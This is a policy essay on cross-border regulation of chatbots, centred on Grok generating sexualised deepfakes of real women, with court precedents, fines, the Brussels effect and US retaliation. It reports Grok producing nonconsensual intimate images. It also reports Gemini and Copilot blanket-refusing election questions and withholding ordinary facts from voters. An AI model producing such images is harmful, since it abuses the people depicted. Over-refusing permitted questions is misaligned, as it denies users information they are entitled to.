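The newest published test appears to date from June 2026, just before SpaceX sold shares to the public. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) examined hundreds of public links to pictures and videos made with Grok Imagine. Dozens led to sexualised material, some of it photorealistic, including videos of celebrities and of the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The pages carried no dates, so some of the material may predate the January restrictions, although users had posted some of the links on X in the preceding few days. The test therefore shows that xAI was still hosting such material, but not how easily a user could make more. The items became unavailable after WIRED contacted the companies.

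In April and again in June, X or xAI removed the specific pictures that journalists had found. Removing pictures is quick and makes later coverage less embarrassing, but it doesn't show whether anyone then fixed the filter that had let them through.

Canada's privacy commissioner also saw no evidence yet that the new limits worked. His preliminary findings, published before the share sale, concluded that xAI might have broken federal privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), which covers both findings. SpaceX told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them over Grok. In November, two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode'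 built to produce nudity* (2026) reports. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test since June, so it's unclear how Grok would fare under the EU ban that took effect on 2 December.

### How OpenAI, Luka and Google limited their changes

Some of the changes OpenAI made in response to Italy's 2023 order also applied outside Italy. Only users in Italy had to confirm their age on a welcome screen before they could use ChatGPT again. People throughout Europe got a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. In the same week, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The age screen might put off new users, so OpenAI had a reason to confine it to Italy, whereas it could advertise the privacy setting everywhere.

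In February 2023, Luka restricted erotic role play on Replika for users in other countries as well as Italy. Many were distressed that a companion they had talked to for months had suddenly turned cold. The next month, Luka restored the feature for users who had joined before February. A regulator that tests a chatbot only once may therefore miss a later reversal.

Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections more widely than any government had asked. In December 2023, it announced limits for the coming American election. On 12 March 2024, less than two weeks after India's advisory on unreliable AI models, it announced the same limits for India, and it extended them to other countries voting that year. Gemini responded to questions about candidates or parties by suggesting Google Search. Anger in India over the answer about Modi may have sped up the restrictions there, but Google had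 already announced the American ones. Google described the limits as a precaution. They avoided offending politicians but also withheld ordinary facts about candidates from voters who had not complained.

### The same request in another country or language

Very few testers have compared results between countries. In mid-January, WIRED's reporters in Britain and the United States were able to remove clothing from photographs using free accounts on Grok's website. This is the clearest published comparison of Grok between countries, but it can't show whether X's geoblocking worked, because X had announced geoblocking only for Grok on X, not for Grok's website. Reuters also had reporters in both countries but did not report their results by country.

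There is better evidence that restrictions varied by language. When AI Forensics put election questions to several chatbots in 2024, Gemini declined to answer 98 per cent of them and Microsoft's Copilot about half, while the web version of ChatGPT had no special limits on such questions. Copilot declined 90 per cent of the questions about the European elections in English but only 28 per cent in German. No German law explains that gap, and the most likely reason is that Microsoft had built or tested its filter mainly in English.

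A regulator in Jakarta or Warsaw can't rely on tests that reporters ran in English, because a chatbot that refuses a request in English may fulfil it in Indonesian or Polish. If a chatbot responds differently to an English request in London and a German one in Berlin, the cause may be the language rather than any change the company made to comply with German law. To tell which, testers would also need to send the English request from Berlin. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Grok's image restrictions, so X's promise to block pictures where they are illegal remains unverified nearly 11 months later.

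## Can one country's standard bind a chatbot everywhere?

X blocks some of Grok's pictures for all users and others only where they are illegal. A woman in Paris may therefore be safe from users in France but not from users in a country with weaker laws. To protect her fully, France would have to change what Grok does for foreigners. The argument that a single government can do this needs five premises:

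1. A state may regulate a chatbot's output that reaches its residents.
2. It can reach someone who is responsible for the chatbot.
3. The penalty costs the company more than complying would.
4. Complying in that country alone is impractical.
5. The government of the developer's home country does not stand in the way.

If all five are true, the company's cheapest choice is to change the chatbot for everyone. If local compliance is easy, the company may change it only for users in the country that complained. Several courts have tried to get around that problem by ordering a worldwide change.

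### Power over what residents see

In 2000 the French anti-racist group LICRA and a Jewish students' union sued the American company Yahoo in Paris. People in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on Yahoo's American auction site, and French law forbids displaying such objects. Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French. Three experts consulted by the court estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70 per cent of visitors from France by their internet addresses, and roughly 90 per cent if it also asked people where they were. The judge gave Yahoo three months to block French users' access to the objects. After that, it would owe 100,000 francs for each day it failed to comply.

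The French order covered only users in France, but in January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions for everyone. Yahoo denied that the ruling was the reason and asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable. A judge in California did so in 2001, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without deciding whether the First Amendment blocks such orders.

Few governments now dispute that a country may regulate what a foreign website offers its residents. The United States does it too. In 2011 American prosecutors charged the founders of foreign poker sites that served players in the United States.

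A national standard that covers only the output that reaches a country can fail to protect people there from undressing images. If a user in Texas has Grok undress a photo of a woman in Paris and sends the result to her employer in London, the image may never reach France. European data protection law may still help her, because it covers data processing connected to the activities of a company's EU office, wherever the computers are. X could respond that its Texas company served the user and its Dublin company was not involved.

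### Orders that cover the whole world

The strongest precedent for a worldwide order comes from Canada. Equustek, a small maker of industrial electronics, had won court orders against a former distributor that was selling products based on Equustek's trade secrets. The distributor ignored the orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed more than 300 of the distributor's pages from google.ca, but the distributor moved its offers to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada voted seven to two to uphold an order requiring Google to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide.

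The Canadian judges thought any country was unlikely to object to stopping these sales, and said Google could ask for a change if the order made it break another country's law. A federal judge in California then ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States. A Canadian court still refused to lift it in 2018, because nothing in American law prohibited Google from complying.

The EU's Court of Justice left the question to national courts in two rulings nine days apart in 2019. The first concerned a €100,000 fine that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had imposed on Google for applying the "right to be forgotten" only to European versions of its search engine. The court held that EU law required Google to remove the results throughout the EU and to seriously discourage Europeans from finding them on other versions. EU law did not require worldwide removal, but it did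 not forbid national authorities to demand it.

The second case concerned Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. A Facebook user had called her a "lousy traitor of the people", much the same insult Grok used against Poland's prime minister. The court held that EU law on intermediaries allowed a national judge to order worldwide removal within the limits of international law, but it said little about what those limits are.

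Australia's 2024 case against X began after a man stabbed a bishop during a sermon near Sydney on 15 April and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day, the eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the video. Meta and Reddit had entirely removed the posts identified to them, according to the commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X agreed only to hide the 65 posts from Australian internet addresses, and the commissioner objected that many Australians use VPNs.

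The court first ordered X to hide the video from everyone, but refused to extend the order after hearing both sides. The law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the video from people in Australia. The judge in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (Kennett, 2024) accepted that this included people with VPNs, and that X could easily have justified deleting the posts. But he did not think it reasonable for an Australian official to decide what people worldwide may see. He relied on the comity of nations, the principle that courts should not read a law as interfering in another country's affairs unless parliament has clearly said so.

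Kennett also had practical objections. Experts for both sides agreed that no American court would enforce the order, and the video was available on other websites. The decision was only interim. The commissioner then dropped the court case and took the dispute to an administrative tribunal, as iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X* reports, so no court gave a final ruling on the worldwide order.

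These rulings leave some room for worldwide orders against conduct that is unlawful almost everywhere, such as selling stolen designs. They offer much less support to a country that wants to enforce its own view of what is too violent or insulting.

### How a generated answer differs from a stored page

All of these orders covered material that already existed. The Australian notice listed 65 web addresses, and anyone could check whether the posts were still there. A chatbot's future answers do not exist yet, so they have no addresses to list. An order to remove them everywhere would be an order to stop the system from producing answers of that kind.

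The Austrian case comes closest to such an order. The Court of Justice allowed judges to order the removal of "equivalent" statements as well as identical ones, provided the host could find them with automated tools and did not have to make its own legal assessment. A court could similarly order a chatbot company to filter the words "traitor" and "Tusk" when they appear together. The filter would block the insult, but it would also block accurate answers about who has called Tusk a traitor and why, and a reworded insult would still get through.

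In October 2019 a judge in Delhi used a different test in a defamation case that the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev had brought against Facebook and other companies. The companies had to remove videos uploaded from India worldwide, but for those uploaded from abroad they only had to block access in India. The test makes sense for a video, but a chatbot's answer has no obvious place of upload. The user might be in Delhi, the computers in Tennessee and the company that runs the account in Texas.

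A worldwide order against a chatbot would also be more intrusive, because it would restrict an unlimited number of future answers, including those that people in other countries read in private. This objection is serious when the answers are about a president, but people abroad lose almost nothing if a chatbot can't show them a stranger's naked body.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

Governments can reach X fairly easily. It has a company in Dublin, an office in Paris that police have searched, and a compliance officer in India. Its links to Musk's other businesses also make it vulnerable. In August 2024, X closed its Brazilian office in a dispute over orders to block accounts. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court then had X blocked nationwide and froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. X gave in after about five weeks,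 when it named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid fines of roughly 28.6 million reais (about US$5 million).

Starlink objected at the time that it was a separate company from X. That argument is weaker now that SpaceX owns both X and the developer of Grok. SpaceX also sells internet access in many countries, where a determined government can act against its customers, licences and bank accounts.

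A company with no offices or assets abroad can ignore foreign regulators. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition system from billions of photographs on the internet, has received fines of roughly €100 million from European data protection authorities and appears to have paid none of them. It has no office in the EU, and American courts traditionally do not enforce another country's penalties.

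### What a fine is worth to X

Bloomberg reported that X had revenue of a little over $2 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests about $2.7 billion for the year. The maximum fine would then be about $162 million under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which allows 6 per cent of revenue, and about $270 million under Britain's Online Safety Act, which allows 10 per cent. If the European Commission can count the whole group's revenue, the DSA maximum would be more than $900 million, because SpaceX reportedly had revenue of more than $15 billion in 2025. The British maximum would rise less, because it counts only revenue from regulated services, which presumably excludes SpaceX's rocket business.

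The €120 million fine X has already received was substantial, at about 5 per cent of its estimated revenue. Other fines have been much smaller relative to revenue. The Commission's €200 million fine against Temu was well under 1 per cent of its parent company's annual revenue. In Australia, X agreed in May 2026 to pay A$650,000, about as much as it takes in every hour and a half. The penalty was for failing in 2023 to properly answer some of the regulator's questions about child abuse material. Wheelahan (2026), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, approved the amount because it was close to the maximum of A$687,500 and would not be "simply a cost of doing business".

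Even a large fine may not produce a worldwide change. Suppose an image editor earns a company $120 million a year, a quarter of it in the EU, and the company sees a 50 per cent chance of a $162 million fine. These figures are invented, apart from the fine:

| The company's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the feature everywhere | $81 million in fines |
| Switch it off in the EU | $30 million in lost revenue |
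| Switch it off everywhere | $120 million in lost revenue |

The company would switch the feature off in the EU and keep it everywhere else. A fine ten times as large would not change that decision, because complying within the EU avoids the fine entirely. A penalty can affect users elsewhere only if local compliance is expensive or legally insufficient.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has studied why companies sometimes follow EU rules all over the world without any order to do so. She named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and described five conditions for it:

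- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the staff, expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is legal in most other places.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas investors can take their money to another country.
- Companies can't easily make one version for the EU and another for everyone else. The obstacle may be legal, technical or simply the cost.

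The EU meets the first three conditions fairly well for chatbots. The fourth also holds, since Europeans won't move abroad to get a different chatbot, but companies can delay a product or withhold it from Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after launching it in the United States and Britain. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

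The last condition depends on which part of the chatbot a rule affects. Training a separate model for each country would be very expensive, so a rule about training data or pre-release testing is likely to affect users everywhere. But the company can easily vary filters and system prompts by country. In this respect, a chatbot is easier to divide by country than Yahoo's auction site was in 2000, when experts expected that the site would fail to identify about one French visitor in ten.

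Rules about particular answers and pictures should therefore have only a weak Brussels effect. X's restrictions partly fit this prediction. X still let Grok generate pictures of real people in bikinis except where such pictures are illegal. But it stopped Grok's public account from editing photographs of real people in this way anywhere in the world, although it could have geoblocked that too. The company may have found the feature too damaging to keep anywhere.

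The EU's new ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes could make it legally harder for companies to offer different versions of a chatbot in different countries. The AI Act covers foreign companies when people use their system's output in the EU. If an American uses a chatbot to make a fake nude image of a Frenchwoman and posts it where people in France see it, the Commission could argue that filtering output only for European users is not enough. Nobody has tested that reading, and the company would reply that it offered the unfiltered version only to Americans.

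### American visas and tariffs

The US government has tried to discourage foreign officials from regulating American platforms. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreign officials responsible for censoring speech that the US Constitution protects. An internal memo gave fining American platforms as an example of censorship, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* (2026). In July the department revoked the visas of the Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes, several of his colleagues and their family members.

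On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the EU fined X, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had warned Musk in a 2024 letter that X could face penalties if it did not curb illegal content. The others worked for non-profits. They included Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published its study of Grok's images a month later. Ahmed was a permanent US resident, and a court stopped the government from detaining him.

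The coalition of researchers that brought the case won a suspension of the policy on 14 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, because it punished people for taking one side of a public debate. Passages quoted in Masnick (2026), *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*, distinguish the "ordinary work" of researchers and fact checkers from acts of foreign governments, such as fines and threats of arrest. The reasoning therefore helps an Ofcom official less than it helps Ahmed. The decision still matters to regulators, because much of what they know about Grok comes from outside researchers, and some foreign researchers in the United States had already stopped travelling or speaking in public.

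The US government has also threatened trade penalties. On 16 December 2025 the US Trade Representative accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including Spotify, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*.

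The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the United States has found unfair. DW explains that the US government conducts the investigation itself, so it both makes the accusation and decides the case. It opened an investigation into Brazil in July 2025, partly over digital trade, according to USTR's *Section 301 Investigations*. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked in July 2026 for another into the DSA and the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies.

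President Trump announced an investigation of the EU on 24 July, a day after the Commission fined Google €890 million. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed", Superville and Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. The Google fine concerned competition, not speech. But Trump objected to the money American companies have to pay, so a fine over Grok's sexual images could provoke the same response even if hardly any American defended the images.

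### Warnings, suits and bills

DiResta and Szóka report that in January 2026, while Britain was considering action against X over Grok, the State Department warned that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech". A week earlier, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had said that acting against Grok's images was a matter of upholding the law, not restricting free speech. Ofcom opened an investigation and kept it open.

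American companies have also gone to court. In February 2025, Trump Media and the video site Rumble sued the Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes in Florida. The judge found that nobody had properly served Moraes's orders in the United States, so the companies did not have to obey them. The message boards 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington that August, arguing that it could not enforce British law against American websites. Two months later Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan refused to pay.

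Since 2010 the SPEECH Act has prevented American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. Some legislators want to go further. In February 2025 a House committee approved the No Censors on our Shores Act, which would bar or deport foreign officials who censor Americans. Wyoming legislators proposed letting Americans sue foreign governments that try to penalise them for speech lawful in the United States.

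Such laws protect a company with all its operations and assets in America, like 4chan. They protect X much less, because the European Commission can collect a fine from X's Dublin company without asking an American judge.

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies, including X, Google and Meta, that they might break American consumer law if they censored Americans to comply with foreign rules. He noted that companies might be tempted to simplify compliance by applying one policy in all countries, which is how the Brussels effect works. His warning gives them a legal reason to geoblock content instead of restricting it everywhere.

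### Have the threats worked?

European officials have rejected the accusations. A Commission spokesperson said that EU technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed. After the visa bans, French President Emmanuel Macron accused Washington of intimidation, and the Commission said it would defend its right to make its own rules.

David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, denied any censorship or discrimination against particular views in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (Kaye, 2026). That fairly describes the fine against X, which concerned transparency, but it is too sweeping for European law in general. A ban on Holocaust denial singles out a point of view, and Germany and France openly defend doing so.

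American pressure has worked on other digital rules. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. South Korea promised in a trade agreement not to discriminate against American companies in its digital policy. ITIF (2026), which wants a tougher American policy, argues that such promises are not enough.

The EU has not visibly retreated. Five weeks after Trump announced his investigation, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, and on 3 December it published preliminary findings against Meta. Any delays caused by American pressure are harder to detect. Vergnolle calls the pressure on European regulators intense and thinks the Grok case could shape the future of the DSA. The case has taken no longer than usual so far, so its pace alone isn't evidence that the threats worked.

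The American government is also divided. California is investigating Grok, other states have sued over its images, and federal law punishes publishing intimate deepfakes. The visa policy was about speech that the Constitution protects, and the Constitution does not protect sexual abuse images of real children. American resistance is therefore strongest over political speech and fines in general, and hardest to justify over the images that did the most harm.

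### Could states act together?

By late January 2026, authorities in at least eight countries had acted against X or xAI, each under its own law, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*. Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*, attribute many of the differences to national politics.

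The obvious place for regulators to coordinate is the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which Ofcom, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and the Irish and Fijian regulators founded in 2022. The network can't investigate or fine anyone. Its members have different powers, and national laws limit what they may tell each other. In the month of the Grok scandal, the network published a paper on age checks, in which it also warned against companies exploiting gaps between jurisdictions. Jahangir asked the members how they were cooperating over Grok and got no details. South Korea's regulator had earlier suggested that the network could one day lead joint investigations, if its members were willing and had the legal authority.

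The Canadian and British privacy regulators jointly investigated a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. In June 2025 Britain fined the company £2.31 million, while Canada, which had no power to fine it, published the same findings. Regulators could likewise test Grok together to learn whether X's geoblocking works, and none of them would need a new law to send the requests.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could comply fully and still offer a chatbot that makes fake nude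 images of strangers. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

Countries could have a worldwide effect without a treaty if enough of them adopted the same rule. A company can easily switch off a feature in three countries. If 60 countries ban it with similar wording, the remaining market may be too small to justify the lawyers and filters needed for a separate version. DiResta and Szóka believe that foreign regulators and public outrage forced Musk to back down in January, although those regulators had hardly coordinated and Apple was also pressing the companies.

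### Whose standard would it be?

The main objection to worldwide rules is that every country could claim the same power. Kennett noted the fear that "a variety of regimes" might use it, "not all" for benign purposes. If France could stop Grok from denying the Holocaust to American users, Turkey could stop it from insulting President Erdoğan to German users, and China could demand that a chatbot in Canada produce nothing that undermines Chinese unity. A company that obeyed every country would have to apply the strictest rules on each subject to all its users.

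Supporters of a common rule can reply that it need only cover sexual images of children and intimate images of people who have not consented. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for such baselines across borders and offers the EU's data protection law as a model. The comparison isn't ideal, because the EU wrote that law alone and other countries followed later.

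The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime may be a better starting point. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It requires members to criminalise child sexual abuse material online and the sharing of intimate images without consent. But its definition of an intimate image is written for recordings of something that was private at the time, so it fits generated pictures badly. Human rights groups also fear that governments will use the convention's surveillance powers against critics.

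Countries would agree most easily on child abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere. No major company openly offers them in the few places where the law is weaker. Agreeing on intimate images of adults would be harder because countries define "intimate" differently. Australian law, for example, can treat a picture of a woman without her headscarf as intimate if she always wears one in public for religious reasons. A rule that every country could accept would probably be as narrow as the EU's ban and miss most of the bikini pictures that started the scandal.

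A narrow rule is harder to misuse than a general power to issue worldwide orders. A filter that recognises naked bodies is of little use to a government that wants to suppress a political opinion. The risk of such censorship is greater if states agree that any of them may order changes for the whole world before they agree on what grounds.

### Models that anyone can download

All five premises assume that a company runs the chatbot, so openly downloadable models weaken each of them. If a man in Lyon runs an image model on his own computer, no foreign service sends anything into France. The French police can still pursue him, but there may be no operator to give orders to. The developer may earn nothing from his copy, so a fine based on revenue has less effect, and an anonymous developer won't pay one. The developer's home government also matters less, because anyone can pass on a copy from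 another country.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't give French users a safer copy and be sure that the unrestricted one stays abroad, so any safeguard has to go into the version it releases worldwide. That ought to produce a strong Brussels effect at release, but there is none afterwards, because users can retrain the model or remove its filters. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, one of its language models, in August 2025, and no regulator can now get the copies people have downloaded changed.

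Rules for large services are still worth having. DiResta and Szóka write that researchers had long expected undressing images to come mainly from open models and to circulate in hidden parts of the internet. Grok made them available to anyone with an X account and posted them under the victim's photograph. A man who uses an open model instead has to find a suitable one and install software, and the result does not automatically appear in front of the woman's friends.

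Governments can also pressure the websites that distribute the models. In May 2025, Civitai, an American site where people share image models, removed models made to imitate real people for all its users, after pressure from payment companies and with new laws approaching in several countries. Two months later, when more duties under Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, Civitai blocked users in Britain but remained available elsewhere.
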